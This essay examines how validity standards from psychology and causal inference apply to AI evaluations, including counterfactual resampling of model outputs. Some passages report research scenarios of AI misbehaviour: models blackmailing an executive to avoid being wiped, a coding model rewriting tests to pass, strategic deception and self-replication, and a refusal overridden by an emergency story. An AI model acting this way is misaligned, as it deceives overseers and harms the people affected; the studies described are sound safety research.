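# Where the analogy between AI evaluations and human-subject experiments breaks down

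## What experiments on people assume about their subjects

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, run to support a claim about that model. Developers use evaluations to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and researchers use them to compare models or study a property such as honesty. Much of the method comes from psychology and education, where researchers have studied for about a century when a test or experiment on people justifies a conclusion. Their standards of validity assume that the subject is a person with a past, a memory and a place in a population. AI models differ from people in each of these respects, so the standards may not apply to them unchanged.

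In 2024 Takemoto gave GPT models, the family behind ChatGPT, a set of moral dilemmas and reported the results much as a psychologist would report results about people. The models' answers seemed to favour saving more lives and putting humans before animals. Oh and Demberg found in 2025 that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of these preferences. Rephrasing the instruction to answer in one word as a polite question also changed the judgements. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, opens with these findings. If changing the labels can reverse the answers, the scores may reflect the format of the question as much as any moral outlook.

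### The thing under test

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on huge amounts of text, and ordinary conversations after training do not change them. One fixed set of trained weights is called a model version, or checkpoint. The context, which is all the text and other input the model has when it produces a response, changes from one use to the next. Each new run starts with a new context and carries nothing over from earlier runs.

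The model uses the context to compute a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), so a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at a temperature of 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. As T approaches zero, the top-scoring token is drawn practically every time. At ordinary temperatures, the same version of a model can give different answers to the same question, so any single answer is one draw from a range of possible ones.

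Many models also work inside a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes how a scaffold gathers chat messages, emails and files into a single input, then converts the model's output into commands that a computer executes. The model's weights may be identical with and without the scaffold, but its inputs and available actions are very different.

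A capability is what a model succeeds at when it tries, while a propensity is what it tends to do across situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains. Takemoto's dilemmas test propensity, and a set of mathematics problems tests capability. A model may score low on the mathematics problems because it did not try, and a model that behaves well in a handful of dilemmas may not do so in other situations.

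### Validity in experiments

The standards for experiments grew out of research on teaching. Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) distinguished internal validity (whether the treatment made a difference in this experiment) from external validity (where else the effect would hold). Cook and Campbell expanded these two types to four in 1979, and Shadish, Cook and Campbell's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002) gave the four their standard form.

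Suppose a school teaches one group of pupils a new arithmetic course and another group the usual one, and the first group scores higher at the end of the year. Statistical conclusion validity is about whether the data and analysis support the stated size and certainty of that gap. Internal validity is about whether the course caused the gap. Construct validity is about whether the score reflects arithmetic ability rather than, say, how fast a child reads the questions. Shadish and colleagues extend construct validity to every label in a study, so "disadvantaged pupils" must also be a fair description of the children who took part. External validity is about whether the result holds for other subjects, settings and times.

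On this view, validity is a property of conclusions, not methods, and no method guarantees it. A choice that strengthens one type of validity often weakens another. For example, a randomised experiment usually strengthens internal validity, but the conditions that make it possible may be unlike those in which anyone wants to use the result. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies the four types to research on how developers train AI models, where the treatment might be extra mathematics data and the outcome a score on a reasoning test.

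The list of threats, or specific reasons a conclusion might be wrong, is the useful part for working researchers. Campbell and Stanley began with twelve, eight of them threats to internal validity. These seven matter most here, with examples that mostly follow Shadish and colleagues.

| Threat to internal validity | What happens | Example with people |
|---|---|---|
| History | An outside event during the study produces the change | Pregnant women in a nutrition programme also receive food stamps |
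| Maturation | Subjects change by themselves as time passes | Preschool children improve because their minds are developing anyway |
| Testing | Taking a test once affects the next score | A pupil looks up an unfamiliar word from the first vocabulary test |
| Instrumentation | The measure itself changes | Observers gain experience and record more accurately |
| Regression to the mean | Subjects with extreme scores score less extremely next time | People enter therapy at their most distressed and recover somewhat without it |
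| Selection | The groups differ before the treatment starts | Parents who volunteer a child for a programme also read to the child more |
| Dropout | Different kinds of subject leave each group | The addicts with the worst prospects quit a discussion group but stay in family therapy |

In the last case family therapy would look worse than it is, simply because it kept the hardest cases.

Before a threat on the list counts as an objection to a study, Shadish and colleagues want a critic to show how it would apply, that it is plausible as well as possible, and that it would push the result in the direction the study found. Food stamps pass all three tests in the nutrition example, because they go to women who meet similar eligibility rules and better food from any source could improve a pregnancy. The lists come partly from logic and partly from experience of failed experiments on people, and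 Shadish and colleagues expect them to change as experience grows. Several entries assume a subject who grows up, gets tired or leaves the study.

### Validity in testing

Experimenters tend to assume that their outcome measure is sound. People who build tests of intelligence or personality cannot assume this, because they have no direct measure of these traits to check the test against. One early remedy was to compare test scores with a criterion, an outcome that matters outside the test, such as later grades or a psychiatrist's diagnosis, and to call their agreement criterion validity.

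Cronbach and Meehl (1955) pointed out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that for many traits no available criterion is better than the test. Psychologists first valued the Binet intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with what their teachers thought of them. But once the scale had proved itself, if a child scored 135 and teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists no longer took this as evidence against the test. Their job was to find out what had distorted the teachers' judgement or held back the child's schoolwork.

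Cronbach and Meehl call the property that a test is meant to measure a construct, which they define as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Evidence that a test measures a construct comes from many related results. They imagine a test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition. So they add further findings to the example. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Ambition now looks like a weak explanation, and the anxiety interpretation is better supported because several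 findings could have contradicted it but did not.

Over the following decades construct validity absorbed the other kinds. Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service argued for a unified concept in 1989. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* defines validity as an "overall evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. The American professional standards for testing now sort the evidence into five sources. For an anxiety questionnaire, evidence from content shows whether the items cover anxiety broadly or only, for example, fear of exams. Evidence from response processes shows whether people answer in the way the interpretation assumes, such as by recalling how they have felt, rather than by ticking the first box. Evidence from internal structure shows whether answers to items that theory groups together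 correlate. Evidence from relations to other variables includes agreement with a criterion as well as correlations like those of test X. Evidence about consequences concerns what happens when a school or an employer acts on the scores.

Testers, as Lin notes, use "construct validity" for the entire argument about what a score means, while experimenters use it for one of four types of validity. Both senses concern whether a score reflects the property its users say they are measuring.

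*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a sharper definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation is not part of the definition. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading skill because both increase with age, but it does not measure reading skill, because reading better does not make children's feet grow. A defender of Messick can reply that researchers can only weigh evidence, since nobody has direct access to the truth about attributes. That is a fair point about how people find out whether a test is valid, but Borsboom and colleagues are defining what it means for a test to be valid.

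The disagreement affects what validation research should study. On the causal account, researchers should focus on how the attribute affects the score, and spend less effort on how it correlates with other attributes. This is hard to do with people, because no researcher can raise a person's intelligence by a known amount and see how the score changes. With a language model, it is already difficult to establish the first condition, that the attribute exists. A model can give plausible answers to an anxiety scale, and the answers can even form neat statistical patterns, but this doesn't show whether the model has anything that deserves to be called anxiety.

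### One subject, two conditions

Claims about cause, including the causal half of Borsboom's definition, run into what Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Take one subject, u, who could receive either a treatment or a control. Let Y₁(u) be the result that u would give under the treatment, and Y₀(u) the result that u would give under the control. (Holland's own subscripts are t and c.) These are u's potential outcomes, and the effect of the treatment on u is the difference between them:

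Y₁(u) − Y₀(u)

No one can observe both terms for the same subject. If a fourth grader spends the year on a new arithmetic programme, there is no score for the same child after that year on the standard programme. Comparing the child's scores before and after the new programme does not provide the missing score. Shadish and colleagues illustrate this with phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease that causes intellectual disability unless a special diet begins in the first weeks of life. A researcher could start the diet in the infants' fourth month and compare the same infants before and after, but by then they are older and the disease has done permanent damage.

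Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the things being compared are similar enough. If a unit responds the same way whenever the researcher tries it, and the first trial doesn't change it, the researcher can apply the control, then the treatment, and subtract one result from the other. If two units are nearly identical, one can stand in for the other. People make these assumptions about light switches, and scientists make them about laboratory equipment. Careful work can make them believable, though never certain, but they are hopeless for a child who is taught arithmetic for a year.

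The other way gives up the individual effect and settles for an average over a population:

T = E(Y₁ − Y₀) = E(Y₁) − E(Y₀)

where E stands for the average over everyone in the population. Different people can now supply the two terms. There is a catch, however. If S records which condition each person received, the data show only E(Y₁ | S = 1), the average among those who got the treatment, and E(Y₀ | S = 0), the average among those who got the control. Suppose the new course adds 5 points to every child's score. Keen parents sign up children who would have scored 70 without it, and the remaining children score 60. The comparison gives 75 − 60 = 15 points, and 10 of those are selection. In general, when the effect is the same for everyone,

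observed difference = T + [E(Y₀ | S = 1) − E(Y₀ | S = 0)]

Randomisation makes the term in brackets zero, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. A coin toss is unrelated to how well a child would have done anyway, so S is independent of both potential outcomes. The observed difference then estimates T.

It estimates only the average effect, T. If the effect varies a great deal between subjects, the average may be irrelevant to any particular one, and Holland adds that estimating it carefully does not help with this. Psychologists can often accept this limitation because they want to know about people in general, but a developer about to release a model wants to know about that particular model.

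### What a person is taken to be

Holland's problem rests on the assumption that a subject has one history. A child who took the new course last year cannot also have spent last year on the old one. That history also gives the subject's answers their meaning, since an item about worrying or making friends presupposes a life in which these things happen. With a model, anyone who has the weights can copy them and start two runs from the same point, one under each condition. The model's answers also don't reflect one life, because what it writes about "its" past draws on text by many people and on the context, and a different context may supply a different past.

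Human memory also shapes the design of experiments. Campbell and Stanley warn against giving several treatments to the same people because the effects of earlier ones "are not usually erasable". The threat of testing, where taking one test affects scores on the next, arises for the same reason. A fresh run of a model starts without the previous exchange, but traces of it can survive, for instance when a scaffold stores notes between runs or when test items end up in the training data of a later version (contamination).

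Experiments on people also assume that the researcher cannot observe the subject's mental processes directly. The professional recommendations that Cronbach and Meehl quote describe the clinical psychologist as estimating a "hypothetical internal process", with no clear behavioural sign to check the estimate against. By contrast, anyone with an AI model's weights and the right software can record the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. Interpreting those numbers is harder, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that understanding of model internals is not yet good enough for rigorous safety evaluation.

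Both traditions also treat the subject as a member of a population that outlasts the study. Pupils who sit a test this year have much in common with those who will sit it in five years, which is why a result about the first group is useful. Developers replace models much faster, and each new version has different weights and so is a different subject. König and colleagues call models a family when they share central parts of their training recipe (the architecture, the data and other training choices), but such a family is not a population of similar individuals from which to draw a sample. They note that a developer can train a model only once at the largest scale.

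## Arguments for and against applying human standards to AI models

Researchers broadly agree that models differ from people in these ways, but they draw different conclusions about testing. Some would keep the standards of psychology and ask for extra evidence, while others would drop tests made for people and build new ones. Still others think models make better experimental subjects than people do. Two researchers recently used a framework from economics to argue that some standards transfer to models and others don't.

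### Keeping the standards and adding to them

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators face much the same task as social scientists. Its framework starts with a loose idea, such as reasoning ability, and defines it explicitly before choosing an instrument and taking measurements. The paper observes that machine-learning researchers tend to skip the definition and go straight to the instrument.

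Lin agrees that the human standards apply, and thinks that research on models must meet more of them at once. Psychologists who study people can often concentrate on either testing or experiments, but a model's output usually serves as both the measure and the outcome. Suppose a researcher adds "everyone agrees" to a prompt (the text given to the model) to see whether social pressure changes its moral judgements. The model's answers are the only measure of those judgements and also the result of the experiment. If the answers change when the options are relabelled, they are too unreliable to show an effect. If the prompts with and without the added words differ in some other way, a consistent pattern in the answers may come from that difference.

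Lin wants evidence that a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated, before any argument about what its scores mean. Random error limits a score's correlation with anything else to the square root of the score's reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.40 cannot correlate with any criterion above √0.40 ≈ 0.63. A model's reliability looks nearly perfect at a temperature of zero, but this may be the setting that least resembles ordinary use.

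The amount of additional evidence Lin asks for depends on the claim. A researcher who uses a model to sort texts may only need to show that it sorts them accurately and consistently. Anyone who says the model reasons about morality also has to show that its scores reflect moral reasoning and don't result from the test conditions.

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) build a framework around this principle. A model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but the same result is weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. So they first ask whether a claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on textbook questions, or about a construct. Then they ask whether the evaluation measured that thing or something else, and what connects the two. Their main example is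 GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The table gives their reading of the evidence in the original GPQA paper.

| Claim based on a GPQA score | Evidence that matters most | What the GPQA paper provides |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer multiple-choice questions in these sciences | Coverage of the subjects, and similar results in other settings | Experts wrote the questions, but some topics may be missing and there is no comparison with other science tests |
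| The model can answer scientific questions in general | Agreement with that wider outcome | Human experts' scores offer a standard, but there is no evidence that GPQA scores predict later performance |
| The model has general reasoning ability | Evidence that the score reflects reasoning | It is unclear whether the score separates reasoning from memorised knowledge |

The framework is hardest to apply to claims about reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test got its meaning from a web of expected relations with other measures, which psychologists call a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues admit that no explicit network exists for AI. Without one, a researcher can see that evidence is missing but has little idea which correlations to expect. They argue that an imperfect evaluation can still support a narrower claim. This seems right for capabilities, but it is less helpful to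 a regulator who needs to know whether a model is deceptive.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) applied the framework to this kind of claim in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They assessed 19 studies of properties that could make a model hard to control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication (a model making and maintaining copies of itself). Three authors rated each study's construct validity, external validity and content validity (how fully the test covers the property). They left out criterion validity because these properties have no gold standard. They added questions rarely needed in tests of people, including whether the researchers had used suitable methods to bring out a capability and whether evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) could have affected the result.

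No study received the top rating for external validity. Uuk and colleagues doubt that studies of the most dangerous properties could ever earn it, since responsible researchers cannot recreate the real conditions. They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", which describes the evidence and is not a probability. A stricter rater would lower five of those six to "speculative", while a more lenient one would raise two to "highly plausible". The ratings are a good guide to where evidence is thin, but they depend too much on the rater to be measurements, and Uuk and colleagues do not claim that they are. The studies also cover only models available up to mid-2025.

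### Building new tests for models

Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, think that a language model's personality or intelligence score may not measure a trait the model has, just as a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Their argument rests on how psychologists make tests. They write questions for a particular group, such as English-speaking adults, collect answers from a sample of that group, and keep the questions whose answers vary together as the theory predicts. A simple model of one answer is

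Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where Xᵢ is the score on question i, ξ is the person's level of the trait, αᵢ is a baseline, εᵢ is noise, and λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. To compare two groups, a researcher needs measurement invariance: at the same level of the trait, members of both groups must have the same chances of giving each answer. In symbols, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ) for every group g, where F is the distribution of answers. Psychologists estimated the loadings from people's answers, so nothing guarantees that they hold for models. If a loading is zero for a model, its answer to that question carries no information about the trait at all.

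Similar average scores do not solve this problem. On the personality test that Sühr and colleagues discuss, human averages for the five traits run from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. Half the questions are reverse-scored, so a model that strongly agrees with both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" gets 5 and 1, an average of 3. A model that agrees with everything therefore scores fairly close to the human averages.

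People and models can also get the same score by solving problems in different ways. Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture. Mitchell's group gave people and three reasoning models puzzles that required working out the rule for changing one coloured grid into another. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. This evidence is indirect, because the stated rule may not be the one the solver used, but it suggests that a correct grid is a less reliable sign of having found the intended rule when it comes from a model.

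The objection is much weaker for narrow skills. A developer who only claims that a model can answer a certain type of chemistry question does not need to show that the model shares a trait with people. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are useful for ranking models. Their position is close to the claim-centred framework, and Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both papers.

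But new tests for AI models would face a similar difficulty. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law could raise a model's average score considerably without making it more intelligent, so the same average may mean different things for two models. A new intelligence test that agrees with older ones might only reflect how much computing went into training. Human tests are calibrated on people, and a better test would have to be calibrated on a representative sample of models. It is unclear what that sample would be, and there may not be one, because many of the thousands of public models derive from a few originals. Sühr and colleagues do not resolve this, but suggest that the field may need methods that do not require a population.

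### Models as better experimental subjects

In April 2023 the developmental psychologist Michael Frank complained that researchers could not reproduce ChatGPT's answers because the service offered neither fixed versions nor random seeds (numbers that make a random draw repeatable). He concluded that they had to treat such systems as "non-human subjects" and borrow principles from experimental psychology (Frank, 2023). *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, an essay from the same year, compared models with young children, whose concepts psychologists also have to infer without assuming that children understand things as adults do.

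Research on infants shows how long it can take to test rival explanations for a result. In 2007 an experiment seemed to show that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill to one that pushes it down. Five years later, other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and in their own experiments babies preferred whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The original team disputed that explanation in 2015. In 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell wants AI researchers to test rival explanations as persistently.

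Researchers can study a model's behavior far more quickly than a person's. *Studying The Alien Mind* (Feuillade--Montixi, 2023) argues that a researcher can fix everything that shapes a model's answer, namely the context, the model version and the sampling settings. Nobody can fix a human participant's mood or childhood in this way. After an interesting response, the researcher can save the context, change one detail and run it again. In the essay's example, a chat model trained to refuse illegal requests explains how to hotwire a car after a user describes an emergency. The researcher can vary the location, the degree of panic and the length of the message to find out which details matter. Researchers can also train models with and without particular examples, or study how a model develops by comparing checkpoints saved during training, whereas following a person's development takes years.

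This is a strong argument about internal validity, but it assumes full access to the model. Frank's complaint still applies to a model that a company offers only through its own service because, as the essay concedes, the company can change the weights without warning or add hidden text to the context.

Even full control over an experiment does not guarantee that only one thing changes. Lin describes a 2023 experiment in which Gui and Toubia raised the price of a product from $5 to $8. The model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices were different too, so the simulated customers' willingness to buy at first rose with the price. Gui and Toubia got a plausible result by telling the model what they were varying, but experimenters usually hide this from human participants to avoid influencing their answers. Because model runs are cheap, a researcher can also try dozens of wordings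 and temperature settings and report only the one that worked.

*Studying The Alien Mind* also questions the use of human tests on models. It notes that scientists once thought people were uniquely good at recognising faces because they had mostly tested other primates on human faces. Feuillade--Montixi sees giving models questionnaires as if each had a single personality as a similar mistake, since a suitable prompt can produce almost any character. The essay is part of a series, *Large Language Model Psychology*, that aims to encourage new research and does not claim to provide rigorous foundations.

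### Standards that transfer and standards that do not

Economists often need to know what people would pay for something nobody sells, such as a cleaner river. They survey people about how they would vote on a policy at a given cost, but have no market price to check the answers against. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies the methods economists developed for judging these surveys to language models, which are also asked many questions that have no correct answer.

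| Concept | Question about a person's answers | Question about a model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the survey describe the policy, cost and choice clearly? | Does the task ask what it is meant to ask, and could the model be recalling it from training? |
| Theoretical validity | Do answers change as economic theory predicts? | Do answers change with what matters and stay the same otherwise? |
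| Convergent validity | Do different measures of the same value agree? | Do different prompts, formats and scoring methods agree? |
| Criterion validity | Do people really pay what they say they would? | Does the model do what it says? |
| Reliability | Does the answer stay the same on repetition? | Does it stay the same across runs and model versions? |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the format reward truthful answers? | Does the setup reward telling users what they want to hear? |
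| Consequentiality | Do people believe the survey matters? | Does the model behave differently when it treats the stakes as real? |

Alexander and Kling tried this with six models and a published survey on water quality in American rivers. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a policy that would cost the household between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. For content validity, they kept the survey's wording but withheld the published name of its water-quality scale to make the models less likely to recall the study.

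One argument for applying human standards is that theoretical validity transfers unchanged, because support should fall as the cost rises, whoever is answering. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 of its first-round runs, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. For the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the share of yes votes at that price fell to zero and 8%, respectively. The advisory role makes the test stricter. A person with inconsistent preferences may just have cognitive limits, but an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers more has made a mistake.

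Convergent validity also applies to AI models, and even the newest ones had problems with it. Their valuations were about four and six times the human averages. When asked in an open-ended question for the highest acceptable tax, Haiku typically answered between $575 and $1,650, although it had approved $3,000 every time in the voting format.

Criterion validity has no direct counterpart for AI models because they never make actual payments. The nearest equivalent is whether a model's actions match its words, which this survey could not test. Reliability is easy to check across runs, and Alexander and Kling ran each question ten times. Checking it across versions is harder because the two newest models were available only under undated names, so a later run might reach a different model. More than three years after Frank's complaint, researchers outside the companies still could not be sure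 which model they were testing.

Incentive compatibility and consequentiality depend on the respondent having something at stake. A person who expects their vote in a survey to affect both a river and their taxes has a reason to answer carefully. Survey designers can use that reason, but they cannot assume a model has one. Alexander and Kling therefore recast both concepts as experimental questions about flattery and evaluation awareness, but they have not yet run the experiments.

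Passing the theoretical tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are right. A model could pass by always recommending a fixed share of income, reduced for distant rivers. The tests also depend on having a theory to test against. Economics predicts what a higher price should do, but no equally accepted theory predicts what should change a model's honesty score. Alexander and Kling also did not swap the order of "Yes" and "No", so a bias towards one option might explain why some models approved almost every price.

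### What would settle the disagreements

Many of these arguments are compatible because they concern different standards. Sühr and colleagues mainly attack construct validity, while Feuillade--Montixi mainly defends internal validity. One can accept that a reworded prompt caused a model to change its answer and still deny that either answer measures honesty. Criterion validity depends on what the test is for. Salaudeen and colleagues can compare a science score with results on other exams, but Uuk and colleagues have no such outcome to compare with a strategic deception score.

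The dispute over human tests is partly about prediction, so researchers could give the same models a human test of a trait and a test of that trait built for models, then compare how well each predicts behaviour elsewhere. If the human test predicted behaviour as well as the new one, and its factor loadings were similar for models and people, there would be little reason to replace it. If only the new test predicted behaviour, Sühr and colleagues would have a much stronger case for replacing human tests. If neither did, the models might not have the trait.

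To assess Feuillade--Montixi's claim, researchers need to see whether the result of a successful rerun holds elsewhere. Suppose removing one sentence from a saved conversation stops a model from giving illegal advice. The extra control has revealed something general if the same change also works in other conversations and in the model's next version. If it works only in the saved conversation, the researcher has strong evidence about that prompt alone.

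Researchers could also test whether a model needs something at stake by giving it the same task twice, once as an exercise and once as a decision that someone will act on. If the results differed, they could not assume that test scores carry over to real use. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the model might recognise both versions as tests.

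## Experiments that rerun the same model under different conditions

Most of these proposals involve giving the same model a task twice. Because both runs can start from exactly the same point, researchers can get much closer to observing both of Holland's potential outcomes than they can with people. They still fall short because chance affects every run.

### How a reset works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether time pressure makes a model cheat at coding. The developer gives the model a program with a failing test and tells it to make the test pass. The model can fix the program, ask the user for help, or cheat by rewriting the test.

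The researcher picks one model version and fixes the temperature, the scaffold and the files the model will see. They then write the context and make a copy that differs in one sentence. One context has a sentence about the release being an hour away, and the other has a neutral sentence of about the same length. The researcher starts 1,000 fresh runs from each context, restoring the files every time and mixing the two conditions so that neither goes first. Finally, someone labels what the model did in each run without knowing which condition it came from.

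Say the model takes the shortcut in 300 of the runs with the deadline and 200 of the runs without it. The estimated effect is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the researcher repeated the whole experiment, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 14 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. These figures cover one scenario only, and other coding tasks might show a different gap.

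A human programmer can provide an outcome under only one of the two conditions, because after fixing the bug they already know the solution. Rerunning a model provides both outcomes, so it measures the effect on a single subject, this model version. Holland's conditions for such a comparison are that the subject responds the same way on every trial and that earlier trials don't change it. A model with fixed weights and a new context comes close to meeting them, as long as "the same way" means with the same probabilities.

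### What one particular run would have done

After a real incident, an investigator might ask whether the model would have rewritten the test without the deadline. For any one of the 300 runs in which it did so under the deadline, the answer cannot be determined from the two totals. The model might have rewritten the test in 200 of those runs anyway, with the deadline causing only the other 100. Or the deadline might have caused all 300 rewrites and prevented them in 200 other runs. Both possibilities, and everything in between, produce rates of 30% with the deadline and 20% without it. More runs would make the estimates of those rates more precise but would not show which possibility is correct.

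The missing ingredient is the randomness in the original run. As Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, point out, a researcher who wants to simulate both outcomes for one case has to record the random noise while the model generates text. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, worked out how to reuse that noise. Their method draws a separate random number u(t) for every possible token t from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks

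next token = the t with the largest value of log p(t) + u(t)

where p(t) is the model's probability for that token. This rule, called Gumbel-Max, reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. To ask what would have happened under another prompt, the researcher changes the prompt, lets the model compute new probabilities, and adds the old random numbers to them.

In one illustration, a model names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. The researchers then change "blue" to "purple" and rerun the model from that point. An ordinary rerun asks for the user's favourite colour instead. A rerun that reuses the random numbers from the original run keeps the shape of the first reply and mentions lavender. Setting the same random seed is not enough to reproduce this, because the edited text is now part of the input and the random numbers no longer line up with the same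 positions.

Two runs that use the same noise can still produce different texts. Chatzi and colleagues renamed the heroine of a short story from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve and generated the story again with the same noise. The opening stayed the same, but the ending changed from loss to a reunion with a lost love. The name alone changed the model's probabilities enough to alter the plot.

The trouble is that many rules for turning noise into tokens give the same probabilities and different counterfactuals. Suppose that the coding model's choice depends on a single token, with these probabilities:

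| | Shortcut | Repair | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the deadline | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Without the deadline | 20% | 50% | 30% |

A simple sampler divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per option, each as long as that option's probability, and picks the option whose segment contains a random number. If the order is shortcut, repair, help, a random number of 0.25 gives a shortcut with the deadline and a repair without it. If the order is repair, shortcut, help, a random number of 0.75 gives a shortcut with the deadline and a request for help without it. Removing the deadline changes about 100 of the 300 shortcuts under either order, but they all become repairs under the first and requests for help under the second. Under Gumbel-Max, about 45 become repairs and about 55 become requests for help. All three samplers produce the same percentages in the table, so it is impossible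 to tell from any amount of output which answer is right.

Chatzi and colleagues chose Gumbel-Max because it has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that another token can replace the original one only if its probability has risen relative to the original's. They acknowledge that this property needs justifying for each application. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that conditioning on an observed token with Gumbel-Max always raises that token's probability in the counterfactual, so some of the resemblance between an original text and its replay is a product of the method.

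A real model uses one particular sampler. The default in PyTorch, a popular library for running models, is a form of Gumbel-Max, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025). An investigator who has the software and the recorded noise can therefore work out what that system would have produced. But the answer could change if the developer swapped the sampler without changing the weights, so it is not purely a fact about the model. For a claim about the model's propensity, the rates of 30% and 20% are the relevant evidence.

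*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) also describes a way to work without a full record, by inferring noise that could have produced a finished text. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the method yields a range of alternatives. A recent application, *Gumbel Machine* (2026), changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise behind a piece of student writing to get a similar piece of a different quality.

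Shared noise can also make averages more precise. If the coding model's choice depended on one token and both conditions used the same Gumbel noise, only about 100 of 1,000 pairs of runs would differ, all in the same direction, and the standard error would fall from 1.9 points to about 0.9. Corvelo Benz and colleagues used this idea to compare models. On computer science questions, sharing noise between two sizes of Meta's Llama model gave equally accurate estimates with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, but there was essentially none for very different models. When a judge model picked the better of two answers, sharing noise changed the ranking. A Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place with separate noise, but the original ranked first alone with shared noise. Researchers who rank models this way should say whether the models shared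 noise.

### Branching from the middle of a run

A researcher can also stop a run partway, keep everything up to that point and continue from there many times. This is especially useful with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Thought Branches* to test whether the reasons a model writes down affect what it does.

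Macar and colleagues borrowed a scenario in which a model manages a company's email. The model learns that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models then blackmail the executive, and their chains of thought may include sentences about putting their own survival first. The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For each sentence, they cut the chain just before it and generated 100 continuations.

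After a sentence is removed, the model may write the same thing a few lines later. The researchers therefore counted how many times they had to remove an idea before it stopped coming back, and measured its effect only in continuations where it never returned. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to get rid of, usually within one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed what the model did. The outcomes with and without them differed by about 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, a measure that is zero when the probabilities are identical. For comparison, the 10-point gap in the coding example is about 0.03. Removing sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat, had a larger effect.

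This is good evidence that the written sentences about survival did little to cause the blackmail in these runs. It is weaker evidence about self-preservation itself because, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge, something inside the model could favour survival without appearing in the text. They also started only from chains that ended in blackmail, all in one scenario, so the result may not hold for other forms of misbehaviour.

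A second experiment compared two ways of editing a chain of thought. Macar and colleagues inserted either handwritten sentences, as earlier researchers had often done, or sentences of similar meaning that the model had produced itself at that point. The handwritten sentences, which expressed doubt or ethical concerns, for example, had little effect on how often the model chose blackmail, while some of the model's own sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect even on the text around them, compared with 11% of the model's own. A researcher who tried only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the model's reasoning has no influence on its actions.

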